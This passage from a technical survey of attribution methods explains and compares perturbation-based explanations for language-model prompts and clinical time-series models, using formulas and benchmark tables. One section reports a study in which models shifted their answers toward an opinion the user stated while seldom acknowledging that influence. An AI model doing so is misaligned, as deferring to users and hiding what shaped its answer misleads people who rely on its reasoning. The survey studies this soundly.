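A generative model already assigns probabilities to text, so it can propose the replacements itself. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score the prompt token xᵢ by averaging over everything that could stand in its place:

score of xᵢ = log p(y | x) − log Σ q(w) p(y | x with w in place of xᵢ)

The sum covers every token w in the vocabulary, and q(w) is the probability of w given the rest of the prompt. A model that reads from left to right cannot compute q(w) directly, because part of the prompt comes after the gap. Shilpika and colleagues obtain it from Bayes' rule:

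q(w) ∝ p(w | text before) · p(text after | text before, w)

This method uses conditional replacement without a second model such as BERT, so the scores depend only on the model being explained. It requires a lot of computation, because the model must be run with every token in the vocabulary for each prompt token.

Like OLM, the method underrates predictable tokens. The sum includes the original token, so it is at least q(xᵢ) p(y | x), and the score cannot exceed −log q(xᵢ). The results fit this pattern, since tokens with scores near zero mostly had few plausible replacements. Shilpika and colleagues consider these low scores correct, as Harbecke does for OLM.

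A negative score means that the response would have been more likely, on average, with other tokens in that token's place. One prompt contained "Passage", followed by a sentence about NASA's Cassini probe and a question about its launch date. Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score because the model favored an ending that belongs to "Sentence". Changing the word to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. Blanking the token could also have given a negative score but would not have identified a replacement.

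Shilpika and colleagues compared their scores with occlusion, ReAGent, LIME and two gradient methods on six models and seven prompts. They used four measures, including a deletion test, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In most cases their method scored best or close to it. The deletion test replaces tokens instead of masking them, which favours methods that score tokens by replacement. Seven prompts is also a very small sample, and ReAGent did not run on the Llama model. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether ReAGent or occlusion is more faithful.

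### Dividing up the effect of the whole prompt

The methods so far make many small changes to a prompt. *DeltaTrace* makes one large change and divides its effect among the tokens. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, replace all the prompt tokens they want to explain with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a text stops. With x₀ as this masked prompt, the total to divide is

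ΔF = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x₀)

DeltaTrace runs the model on both the original and masked prompts, then works backwards through its calculations to divide up the difference in output. Ordinary gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, but masking a prompt is a large change. Suppose one step of the network squares its input, and the input is 1 for the masked prompt and 3 for the original. The gradient at 3 is 6, which over a distance of 2 predicts a change of 12, but the result actually changes by 8, from 1 to 9. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, (9 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 4, which gives the correct change. When two multiplied quantities both change, it splits their joint effect equally between them.

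At the bottom of the network, each token's score is its slope multiplied by the difference between its embedding and the end-of-sequence embedding. The scores add up to ΔF, so a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Tokens with positive scores support the response, and those with negative scores oppose it. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the prompt is.

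The shares can add up to the exact total without each being right, because other ways of splitting joint effects would give the same total. The comparison also starts from a prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens, which the model may not treat as missing text.

Liang and colleagues tested seven methods on 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B. One of them, "Perturbation", masks parts of the prompt separately, so the results include the comparison between occlusion and ReAGent that Zhao and Shan left out. The table shows four of the 13 tasks. The deletion score is the area under the curve as the test masks high-scoring tokens, so lower is better. "Evidence found" is the percentage of annotated evidence among the top-ranked tokens. For HotpotQA, it is the percentage of questions for which the method selected every supporting fact.

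| Task | Measure | Separate masks | ReAGent | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up two keys | Deletion score | 0.095 | 0.117 | 0.072 |
| | Evidence found | 39% | 24% | 67% |
| Find two values of one key | Deletion score | 0.134 | 0.188 | 0.060 |
| | Evidence found | 25% | 18% | 78% |
| Follow variable assignments | Deletion score | 0.384 | 0.438 | 0.100 |
| | Evidence found | 27% | 27% | 94% |
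| HotpotQA (combining facts) | Deletion score | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.028 |
| | Evidence found | 35% | 35% | 85% |

Separate masks had a better deletion score than ReAGent on 12 of the 13 tasks. But the deletion test masks tokens with the end-of-sequence token, so it favours masking methods, most of all DeltaTrace, which uses the same token. On the evidence measure, which involves no masking, separate masks did better than ReAGent on nine of 11 tasks and tied on one. Agreement with annotations usually measures plausibility, but it is a better indicator of faithfulness in the lookup tasks. The evidence in those tasks is a sentence inserted into the prompt, and a model that gives the right value almost certainly got it from that sentence.

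These results slightly favour occlusion over ReAGent for long prompts, although both methods missed most of the evidence. ReAGent also differs from separate masks in how many tokens it changes at once and how it combines the results, so this comparison does not show that realistic replacement is worse in general.

### Why this word and not another

All the scores so far explain why a response was likely, which can be too broad a question. If a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", the explanation has to cover several features of that word at once, such as being a verb, ending in "-ing" and describing something dogs do. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate these features by asking why the model predicted "barking" instead of a foil such as "crying".

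Their method, contrastive erasure, combines a foil in the output with occlusion of the input:

score of xᵢ = [q(target | x) − q(target | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x₋ᵢ)]

Here q is the model's output for a word, and x₋ᵢ is the prompt with the embedding of token i set to zero. The first bracket is the ordinary occlusion score of the target, and the second is the foil's. A token that raises the output for both words equally scores zero.

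Some invented log-probabilities show the effect. With the full prompt, they are −1.0 for "barking", −4.0 for "crying" and −2.0 for "walking".

| Erased word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | Ordinary score | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | −5.0 | −7.5 | −5.8 | **4.0** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "dog" | −3.5 | −4.0 | −3.3 | 2.5 | **2.5** | 1.2 |
| "stop" | −1.8 | −4.6 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | **1.8** |

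Erasing "from" makes "barking" much less likely, but it lowers the probability of "crying" nearly as much, so "from" explains the verb's form rather than the choice of verb. "Dog" explains why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it predicts "barking" rather than "walking", since people more often ask someone to stop a noise. All three explanations use the same four runs of the model, because each run returns a value for every word in the vocabulary. Trying another output foil therefore takes almost no extra computation, whereas trying another input foil requires a new run.

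Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Grammar rules identify the word that decides between the two, here "teenagers". For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive versions of three methods generally ranked the deciding word higher than the ordinary versions did. For most methods, the advantage was larger when that word was further from the prediction. The test assumes that the models follow the same grammar rules, so the results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem.

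Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. The difference in accuracy is small, although Yin and Neubig report it as statistically significant. The students rated 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations useful, compared with 64.9% of the contrastive ones. With contrastive erasure, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 52.3% when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, but fell from 79% to 77% when it had chosen the right one.

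Contrastive erasure compares the target with a foil in the output, but it still puts a row of zeros in the input. If the zeros disturb the target and the foil differently, that difference affects the score. The same formula works with a realistic replacement instead of zeros.

### Adding a sentence to the prompt

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompts that a person could have written. Both describe a personal conflict and ask whether the prompt's author is in the wrong, but one adds the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

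One method generates a response to each version of the prompt, then runs both responses under both prompts. At every position, it takes the most likely next tokens under either prompt, along with the token actually written, and uses the KL divergence to compare their probabilities under the two prompts. This can reveal an influence that the text does not show. For example, the model may write "service" under both prompts but give "behavior" a much higher probability under one of them.

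The suggestion lowered final-answer accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword search of 500 responses per model, followed by manual checks, found that only 4 of Gemma's responses and 113 of DeepSeek's acknowledged the suggestion.

To find where the suggestion acts, Im and colleagues trained a small network to adjust the model's internal activations so that one prompt produces the probabilities of the other. For DeepSeek, this removed 47.8% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The most important adjustments were often at spaces, punctuation marks and the words of the question, rather than at words that carry the argument. As a check, they copied activations at those positions from one run to the other in the unmodified models. This removed 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek,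 so these positions carry part of the suggestion's influence.

Because the edit is ordinary language, the comparison avoids unfamiliar fillers. However, a researcher must choose the edit in advance, and the result describes the effect of that edit without ranking the other parts of the prompt.

### Removing a word, a sentence or a document

The methods compare different inputs and outputs, so their scores are not interchangeable.

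| Method | What the altered prompt contains | What the method compares |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | The context without some of its sentences | Log-odds of the response |
| ReAGent | RoBERTa's predictions in place of 30% of the tokens | Probability of the next token |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Every possible token in one place, weighted by the model | Log-probability of the response |
| DeltaTrace | End-of-sequence tokens in place of all explained tokens | Log-probability of the response |
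| Contrastive erasure | A zero embedding in place of one token | Difference between two possible next words |
| Behavioural counterfactuals | One sentence more or less | Probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along the response |

The size of the removed part affects how natural the altered prompt is. If a user pastes in five articles and asks a question, deleting one leaves an ordinary prompt with four articles. Deleting "not" or "1997" from an article leaves a sentence that is false or broken. Occlusion by deletion is therefore nearly the same as realistic replacement for whole documents, and the choice between them matters most for single words.

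Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly remove sentences. Their method, ContextCite, is a version of LIME that deletes sentences at random, half of them on average, and fits a linear model in which most sentences score zero. For an article about Antarctica with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. ContextCite leaves whole sentences rather than the fragments that LIME usually leaves, although a "he" or "this" may lose what it refers to.

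Conditional scores also have a higher limit for larger parts, because the context may predict one word almost perfectly but rarely predicts a whole sentence. If the model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.5, the probability of the sentence is about 0.001, and its score can reach 6.9 nats instead of 0.7 for a single token. However, a method would have to sample replacements, because it can't average over every possible sentence.

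Choosing a larger part of the prompt to remove helps only if the method deletes it. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model relies on a picture by replacing all the image tokens with the padding token. The replaced part is large, but the model still receives a long run of padding instead of an ordinary prompt without a picture.

Even a natural prompt can give a misleading score when the response is fixed. If an answer begins "According to the second article", deleting any article may make those words less likely, even if the model used none of that article's facts. Scoring only the statement of interest reduces this problem. A score for a whole document also does not show which of its sentences mattered. Two articles that report the same fact can both score near zero under leave-one-out.

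For a long prompt, it makes sense to delete whole documents or sentences first, and then examine words only within the sentences that affect the answer. Replacing a word with a chosen alternative is often easier to interpret than blanking it out. For example, changing "1997" to "1998" keeps the sentence intact and tests whether the model's answer changes with the date in the text.

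## Time series: sampling what could have been observed

The usual fillers for a missing reading in a time series are zero, an average or the last value carried forward, and all of them can mislead a model. A heart rate of zero is evidence of cardiac arrest. An average heart rate of 80 looks like a sudden recovery if the patient's rate has been 120 all day.

Neighbouring readings also largely duplicate each other, so removing one hour's heart rate may barely change the prediction even if the model relies heavily on heart rate.

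Three related methods replace readings with samples from a generator, a second model trained to predict readings from earlier ones. They differ in which readings they replace and which predictions they examine.

### Replacing the latest reading

The first version of *What went wrong and when?* (2020) defined the importance of a reading as the change in the model's prediction if it had not seen that reading, averaged over plausible alternatives. For a reading that has just arrived, the generator can base those alternatives on everything recorded earlier:

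score of xᵢ,ₜ = f(record up to t) − E[ f(record up to t, with a draw in place of xᵢ,ₜ) ]

The generator draws a replacement for xᵢ,ₜ, the value of signal i at hour t, from p(xᵢ,ₜ | all readings before t). This is conditional replacement, except that the generator does not condition on the other signals at hour t.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A model adds one risk point for every heartbeat per minute above 80 and one for every mmHg of systolic blood pressure below 120, and subtracts points in the opposite cases. A patient's heart rate has been close to 120 all day and is 120 now. Her blood pressure was normal until this hour, when it fell to 90. Her score is 40 + 30 = 70. Given her earlier readings, the generator produces an average heart rate of 118 and an average pressure of 116.

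| Replacement | Score of heart rate | Score of blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 120 | −90 |
| Average patient (80 and 120) | 40 | 30 |
| Draw given the past | 2 | 26 |

Filling in zero makes low blood pressure appear to reduce the risk, because a pressure of zero would be even worse. Filling in the average ranks heart rate first and explains why this patient's risk is higher than an average patient's. Filling in a sampled value ranks blood pressure first and explains what the latest hour added. Heart rate scores only 2 with this method because the past predicts it, just as "stepping" predicts "stone" in "a good stepping stone". The model still uses heart rate, which supplies 40 of the 70 points.

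The result depends on the generator. If its predictions were too close to the average patient's values and it predicted a heart rate of 90, heart rate would score 30 and rank first again. If it had learned to predict the fall in blood pressure and gave a pressure of 92, both readings would score 2, although the patient's risk is high.

### FIT and the shift in the prediction

In the published version of the paper, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020) reversed the procedure. Their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), keeps the reading of interest and replaces all the others from the same hour. The score is a difference between two KL divergences:

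score = KL( p(y | all readings up to t) ‖ p(y | readings up to t−1) ) − KL( p(y | all readings up to t) ‖ p(y | readings up to t−1, and xᵢ,ₜ) )

The first term measures how much the prediction changed between hour t−1 and hour t. The second measures how much of that change remains unexplained when the model receives only xᵢ,ₜ from the new hour. A reading that explains the whole change makes the second term zero and gets the highest possible score.

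Suppose the predicted risk of death rises from 0.20 to 0.60 in one hour, so the first term is 0.38. The table gives invented outputs for three of the new readings.

| Only new reading kept | Predicted risk | Unexplained shift | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, which has fallen sharply | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Heart rate, unchanged | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Temperature, back to normal | 0.15 | 0.53 | −0.15 |

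Temperature scores below zero because, on its own, it would have moved the prediction in the wrong direction.

FIT's generator receives the past and the reading being scored, so the values it draws for the other signals should be consistent with that reading. However, FIT can give credit to readings the model never uses. Suppose a record contains blood pressure from both an arm cuff and a sensor in an artery, and the model uses only the sensor. The generator can estimate the sensor's value from the cuff reading, so the cuff also gets a high score. Conditional Shapley values had the same problem with the two-word model, where they gave credit to the word the model did not use.

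Errors in the generator affect every score, because each score requires draws for all the other signals. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested the generator's contribution on simulated data by replacing it with simpler ways of filling in values. ROC-AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.53 with the last value carried forward and to 0.48 with the mean, both close to chance. This is the most direct evidence that realistic replacements help FIT, because nothing else in the method changed.

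The generator models the readings at each hour with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve for several quantities at once. A reviewer of *What went wrong and when?* for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) objected that a Gaussian does not suit yes-or-no values, which are common in hospital records, and becomes hard to estimate when there are many signals.

The same reviewer pointed out that FIT assigns importance to a reading only for its immediate effect. Suppose an alarm goes off when a signal is high for two hours in a row. FIT assigns importance to the second high reading but none to the first, though the alarm depends on both.

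### WinIT and delayed effects

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) to capture delayed effects. Instead of one reading, it replaces a run of readings from the same signal. Let i(a, b) be the size of the change in the prediction at hour b when the generator replaces the signal from hour a to hour b. Then

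score of hour a for the prediction at hour b = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b)

When a and b are the same hour, the score is i(a, a). Replacing the whole run prevents the model from recovering a missing reading from later ones, and the subtraction then isolates hour a's contribution.

Suppose a spike at hour 10 changes the prediction at hour 12, and count a complete change of prediction as 1.

| Hour scored | Replace from this hour to hour 12 | Replace from the next hour to hour 12 | Score |
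|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | – | 0 |

WinIT assigns all the importance to hour 10, whereas replacing only the reading at hour 12 would have changed nothing. The final score averages over the predictions in a window. If the window is ten hours long and the new prediction persists, hour 10 scores 0.8, because the spike affects eight of the ten predictions from hour 10 to hour 19. With a one-hour window, WinIT is essentially the same as replacing the latest reading.

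WinIT's generator receives only the readings before hour a, so the values it produces may not fit the other signals, which keep their recorded values throughout the run. If a patient's blood pressure falls from 120/80 to 70/45, the generator may produce a systolic pressure of about 118 while the recorded diastolic pressure is 45. The model may then respond to this unrealistic pair rather than to the loss of information. FIT avoids this by drawing the other signals to match the one it keeps.

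Longer runs are also harder to predict. Leung and colleagues' generator treats the hours of a run as independent once the past is known, so a sampled heart rate can jump up and down as a real one rarely does. They averaged only three samples per score and report that taking more did not help much.

### Simulated data with known answers

Both papers compare their methods with two kinds of occlusion. "Feature occlusion" replaces a reading with random noise from a uniform distribution. "Augmented feature occlusion" uses real values of the same signal from the dataset, so it is marginal replacement.

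The simulated datasets each have three signals:

- In Spike, the correct label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular signal and stays there. Only that reading counts as important.
- In Delayed Spike, which Leung and colleagues added, the label changes two steps after the spike.
- In State, a hidden state determines which signal controls the label. The controlling signal counts as important only at the moment when the state changes.
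- Switch-Feature is a harder version of State with smoother signals.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This is 1 when the important readings rank above all others, and it is close to 0 for random scores because very few readings are important.

| Dataset | Experiment | Random noise | Real values | FIT | WinIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Tonekaboni and colleagues | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.866 | – |
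| Spike | Leung and colleagues | 0.187 | 0.944 | 0.803 | 1.000 |
| State | Tonekaboni and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.171 | – |
| State | Leung and colleagues | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.230 | 0.260 |
| Switch-Feature | Tonekaboni and colleagues | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.159 | – |
| Delayed Spike | Leung and colleagues | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

FIT outperforms occlusion by a large margin on State and Switch-Feature, and Leung and colleagues reproduced this result on State. But the benchmark's definition of importance favours FIT. It counts the controlling signal as important only when the state changes, even though the signal affects the label at every step. The benchmark therefore penalizes a method that scores the signal highly throughout, although that method is arguably right. FIT measures shifts in the prediction, which nearly matches the benchmark's definition.

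On Spike, where the right answer is undisputed, marginal replacement beat FIT in both papers. The other results were less consistent between the papers. Random noise scored 0.894 in one and 0.187 in the other, where its score also varied greatly between training runs. DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline input back through the network, rose from 0.520 to 0.887.

FIT failed on Delayed Spike, ranking the important reading about 168th out of 240 on average. When the prediction changes, the spike is already two steps in the past, so it remains in the model's input whichever new reading FIT keeps. The second term of FIT's formula is therefore close to zero for all three new readings, so each gets nearly full credit and the spike gets none.

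WinIT solved this task almost perfectly. Its accuracy rose substantially as the window grew to three steps, just long enough to cover the delay, and then levelled off. The longer window therefore matters more here than realistic sampling, which FIT also uses, and DeepLIFT scored 0.883 without any sampling.

On State, Dynamask, a method that learns a mask, had the best result in Leung and colleagues' main comparison, at 0.278. But many of Dynamask's scores are tied, and its result fell to 0.038 under another standard way of calculating the area, while WinIT's stayed at 0.260.

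### Hospital records

The hospital experiments use MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. A recurrent neural network reads 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory results, one hour at a time, and predicts whether the patient will die. A second model predicts treatments such as ventilation.

Both papers rely on deletion tests here because the correct explanations are not known. They remove either the 5% of readings ranked most important across all patients or the 50 ranked most important for each patient, then measure how far the model's AUROC falls, where a larger fall counts as a better explanation.

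| Task and readings removed | Experiment | Random noise | Real values | FIT | WinIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, top 5% | Tonekaboni and colleagues | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.046 | – |
| Death, top 5% | Leung and colleagues | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| Death, top 50 | Tonekaboni and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.068 | 0.133 | – |
| Death, top 50 | Leung and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
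| Treatment, top 5% | Tonekaboni and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.024 | – |
| Treatment, top 50 | Tonekaboni and colleagues | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.050 | – |

FIT beat both kinds of occlusion at explaining predictions of death in both papers. Its advantage is clear when the top 5% of readings are removed. When the top 50 readings are removed, the advantage is within the variation between runs, and in the later experiment FIT beat random noise by only 0.006. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran the top-50 test only on patients whose risk had changed greatly, which may partly explain their larger figures.

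FIT had no real advantage on the treatment task. It scored slightly lower than random noise when the top 50 readings were removed, and a gradient-based version of SHAP did best, at 0.072.

Real values did no better than random noise on most of these tests, so drawing them from the whole dataset does not seem to be enough. A heart rate from another patient can be as out of place in this patient's record as a random number.

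WinIT's lead is larger, but the test resembles WinIT's own method. To remove a reading, both papers carry the previous value forward to the end of the record, because later readings would otherwise reveal it. WinIT also replaces a run of readings with values predicted from the past, and for a steady signal the two replacements are nearly the same. The test also favors methods that choose early readings, because removing hour 2 of 48 overwrites 47 values and removing hour 47 overwrites only two.

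Leung and colleagues addressed the second problem with two other rules. One stops overwriting when the signal has moved by more than one standard deviation, and the other also fixes the total number of overwritten values. WinIT's first place is fairly robust, since it held under both rules, although its fall in AUROC for the top 50 shrank from 0.099 to 0.076 under the first. The order of FIT, occlusion and the gradient methods changed, so FIT's place relative to gradient methods depends on the test.

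Even the highest-scored readings may have little effect on a model's decisions. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), which introduced Dynamask, repeated the experiment on predicting death but replaced the selected readings with the signal's average over time, and the predicted class rarely changed.

### Later comparisons

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests FIT and WinIT on series with two readings, where the second depends on the first. One model uses only the second reading, and another uses both. FIT and WinIT gave the first reading a score of zero for both models, even though one of them uses it directly. KernelSHAP, which uses marginal replacement, correctly scored the first reading 0.00 for the model that doesn't use it and 0.42 for the model that does.

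The paper still describes FIT and WinIT as promising because they never assigned importance to an unused reading. This is weak evidence in their favour, since a method that always returned zero would do equally well. The test may also be unusually hard for them, because a generator has no earlier readings from which to predict the first one.

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 interpretability methods to a model that uses 231 signals to predict circulatory failure, with a new prediction every five minutes. For the two patients they studied, FIT's scores changed abruptly from one step to the next, although a patient's condition usually changes gradually. They prefer learned masks, which can force the scores to be smooth.

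Smooth scores look more plausible, but they don't necessarily reflect the model more faithfully. FIT measures how much new information a reading adds, so it should give a high score when blood pressure falls and a low score while the pressure stays low. Someone who wants to know which signals keep the predicted risk high needs a different score, such as the comparison with an average patient.

A newer paper, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), explains predictions through patterns in a network's internal activations, without sampling readings. It compares this method with FIT, WinIT and others on MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV. The method had the highest faithfulness score for four of the five networks tested.

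The main test replaces each removed reading with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable, as an approximation to conditional sampling. This keeps the record realistic, but the problem is again that neighbouring values can be very similar. If the heart rate is 119, 120 and 121 in successive hours, replacing the middle value with either neighbour removes almost no information. The test can therefore underrate a method that correctly identifies a steady signal as important.

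## Time series: learned masks, other-class values and regenerated regions

FIT and WinIT score each reading, or each run of readings, separately. A learned mask instead looks for a small set of readings that is enough to produce the model's prediction. An optimizer gives every reading a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the model receives

m · x + (1 − m) · r

where x is the recorded value and r is its replacement. A reading with m = 1 keeps its value, and m = 0 replaces it completely. The optimizer adjusts all the mask values together, trying to preserve the prediction while keeping as few readings as possible. The final mask values are the importance scores.

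Learned masks help with duplicate readings, whose importance leave-one-out underestimates. If either of two readings is enough for the prediction, a mask has to keep one of them, though the choice may be arbitrary.

### Local averages and learned values

Dynamask, the method introduced in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, computes the replacement value r from nearby readings of the same signal. It can use the average of the readings on both sides, the average of the current and earlier readings, or a blur that gives the closest readings the most weight. The user chooses what fraction of the readings to keep. The optimizer minimizes the change in the prediction plus a penalty for missing that fraction and an optional penalty for mask values that jump from one reading to the next.

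Replacing readings with a local average flattens a brief spike but barely changes a steady signal, because neighbouring readings are similar. If the heart rate is constantly high, the mask can replace every reading and the model's input will still show a high heart rate.

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, had a different objection, that local averages ignore patterns that repeat over long periods. He imagines a signal with regular spikes followed by one larger spike. Flattening the third regular spike makes the series look unusual, so the prediction may change even if only the last spike matters. His method trains a neural network, NN, to supply the replacement values, and learns it together with the mask by minimizing

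λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖NN(x)‖₁ + L( f(x), f(m · x + (1 − m) · NN(x)) )

The first term is the sum of the mask values, so it favours keeping few readings. The last term, L, measures how far the prediction has moved. The middle term pulls the replacements towards zero. Without it, the network could copy the input, and the mask could then drop every reading without changing the prediction. This happens when the middle term is weak. On simulated data, lowering its weight, λ₂, from 1 to 0.1 reduced recall, the share of the truly important readings that the method found, from 0.75 to 0.08.

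The learned network will probably replace the third spike with another spike, so the third spike will score near zero, as predictable words do under conditional replacement. This score is correct if the model uses only the last spike, but wrong if it counts spikes. The network is also trained to preserve the prediction, so it may learn to put evidence for the prediction into the replacement values.

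Enguehard tested the method on the model that predicts death in intensive care from MIMIC-III data. He removed the 20% of readings that each explanation ranked highest and measured the cross-entropy between the new and original predictions, which rises as the predictions diverge. He also tested a version of his method that always uses zero as the replacement.

| Replacement used to learn the mask | Test fills in the patient's average | Test fills in zeros |
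|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Always zero | 0.116 | 0.305 |
| Learned from past and future readings | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| Learned from past readings only | 0.122 | 0.344 |

Most of the improvement over Dynamask therefore does not come from learning the replacement values. Enguehard attributes it to the data being normalized, which makes zero the average over all patients. Dynamask used each patient's own average over time, which is often close to the reading it replaces. He also dropped Dynamask's requirement that a fixed fraction of readings be kept, which may account for part of the gain.

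The test with zeros also suits his method, which learned its masks with replacements at or near zero. Its gain over Dynamask is far smaller when the test fills in the patient's average instead.

The masks marked the latest hours as the most important, a finding that doesn't depend on this comparison. Enguehard checked it by hiding blocks of hours directly. Hiding early hours had little effect, but hiding the last 12 changed every death prediction he examined to survival.

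### Learned values from another cluster

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, argue that replacements should be realistic but should not resemble the original. Zeros and averages can distort the shape of a series, while blurred and learned values can stay so close to the original that they still reveal its class. Their method, ContraLSP, trains its replacement network with a triplet loss, which compares distances to two groups of examples. It sorts the replacement series into two clusters by similarity and adds this penalty for each series:

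max(0, D_other − D_own − b) + ‖r‖₁

D_own and D_other are the average distances from the replacement r to examples in its own cluster and in the other cluster, and the margin b is set to 1. The first part of the penalty pushes the replacement towards the other cluster, and the second keeps the replacement small. The full objective adds this penalty to the change in the prediction and the number of readings kept.

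ContraLSP also changes the mask. Its gates push mask values towards 0 or 1, and a second network smooths them over time.

The table compares the three mask methods on the State benchmark by precision (the share of selected readings that are truly important) and recall, each averaged over all cut-offs. The Dynamask paper counts the controlling signal as important at every step, not only when the hidden state changes.

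| Experiment | Dynamask | Enguehard's method | ContraLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask paper | 0.88 / 0.70 | – | – |
| Enguehard | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.78 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.36 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

Dynamask's reported precision ranges from 0.36 to 0.88, depending on who ran it. Enguehard attributes the difference between his figures and the original ones to errors in Dynamask's code. The size of any reported gain over Dynamask is therefore uncertain, but a later comparison also found Dynamask weak. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on five datasets where the important readings are known, and integrated gradients had a higher AUPRC on all five.

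ContraLSP's lead over Enguehard's method is small on State. It is larger on Switch-Feature, where ContraLSP's recall is 0.80, compared with 0.65 for Enguehard's method, at almost the same precision. On MIMIC-III, when the test uses zeros as replacement values, the change in the prediction is 0.357 for ContraLSP and 0.318 for Enguehard's method.

The counterfactual values seem to contribute little to these gains. When Liu and colleagues removed the triplet loss, precision on State fell only from 0.90 to 0.88 and recall from 0.81 to 0.80. Removing the smoothing network lowered precision to 0.77. They also report that ContraLSP cut the mask's entropy, a measure of how many values are not close to 0 or 1, by an average of 90%. But entropy was even lower with both the triplet loss and the smoothing network removed, so the sharper masks must come from something else, most likely the gates.

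Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactuals may be too weak because the method never uses class labels. A series from the other cluster may belong to the same class. *TimeSAE* (2026) reports a larger benefit from counterfactual training in a different kind of explainer, where removing the counterfactual part of the objective lowered AUPRC by up to 13.9% on one simulated dataset.

Learned masks also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a reading supports the prediction or counts against it. *TIMING* (2025) found that Enguehard's method and ContraLSP tend to give zero importance to readings that count against the prediction. One likely reason is that a mask can remove a supporting reading and an opposing one together without changing the prediction.

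### Values from the nearest example of another class

Li, Bahri and colleagues (2024), in *M-CELS*, take replacements from a real series that belongs to a different class. For a series x, M-CELS first picks the other class, which is the one the model considers second most likely. It then finds the training example of that class closest to x, the "nearest unlike neighbour", and mixes the two:

x′ = x · (1 − θ) + nun · θ

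Here nun is the neighbour and θ is a mask with one value for each reading. The roles are reversed compared with Dynamask, since θ = 1 replaces a reading and θ = 0 keeps it. The optimizer looks for a small, smooth θ that changes the predicted class, by minimizing

λ · [1 − P(other class | x′)] + average of θ + average squared jump in θ

Suppose a patient's hourly heart rates are 118, 120 and 121, the neighbour's are 117, 82 and 80, and θ is 0, 1 and 0.6. The model receives 118, 82 and 96.4. The first value comes from the patient, the second comes from the neighbour, and the third is a weighted average that appears in neither series.

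Because the neighbour is an input foil, the scores show only which differences between this patient and a similar patient in the other class account for their different predictions. This is narrower than what the scores from a mask that fills in averages show. If both patients have a fever, replacing one temperature with the other changes nothing, so temperature scores zero even if the model relies on it heavily. That zero is correct when explaining why the model predicted one class rather than the other, but the scores are misleading as a list of what the model used.

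Among four methods compared on seven public datasets, M-CELS produced the highest average probability for the other class and left the largest share of readings unchanged. But when Zheng and colleagues used a different type of classifier, M-CELS changed the prediction to the chosen class for only 23% of electrocardiograms and 10% of brain recordings from a study of epilepsy.

Two rival methods that also borrow values from other-class examples changed the prediction every time on these datasets, but only by replacing most of each series. Replacing a whole series with its neighbour nearly always changes the predicted class, but it does not show which parts of the series mattered. M-CELS can change too little. Its average mask value was only about 0.02 for the electrocardiograms and 0.01 for the brain recordings. This may be partly because M-CELS sets every value of θ up to 0.5 to zero after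 the optimizer finishes, which can undo small changes that the new prediction depended on. If the prediction stays the same, the mask does not show what would change it.

### Regenerating whole regions

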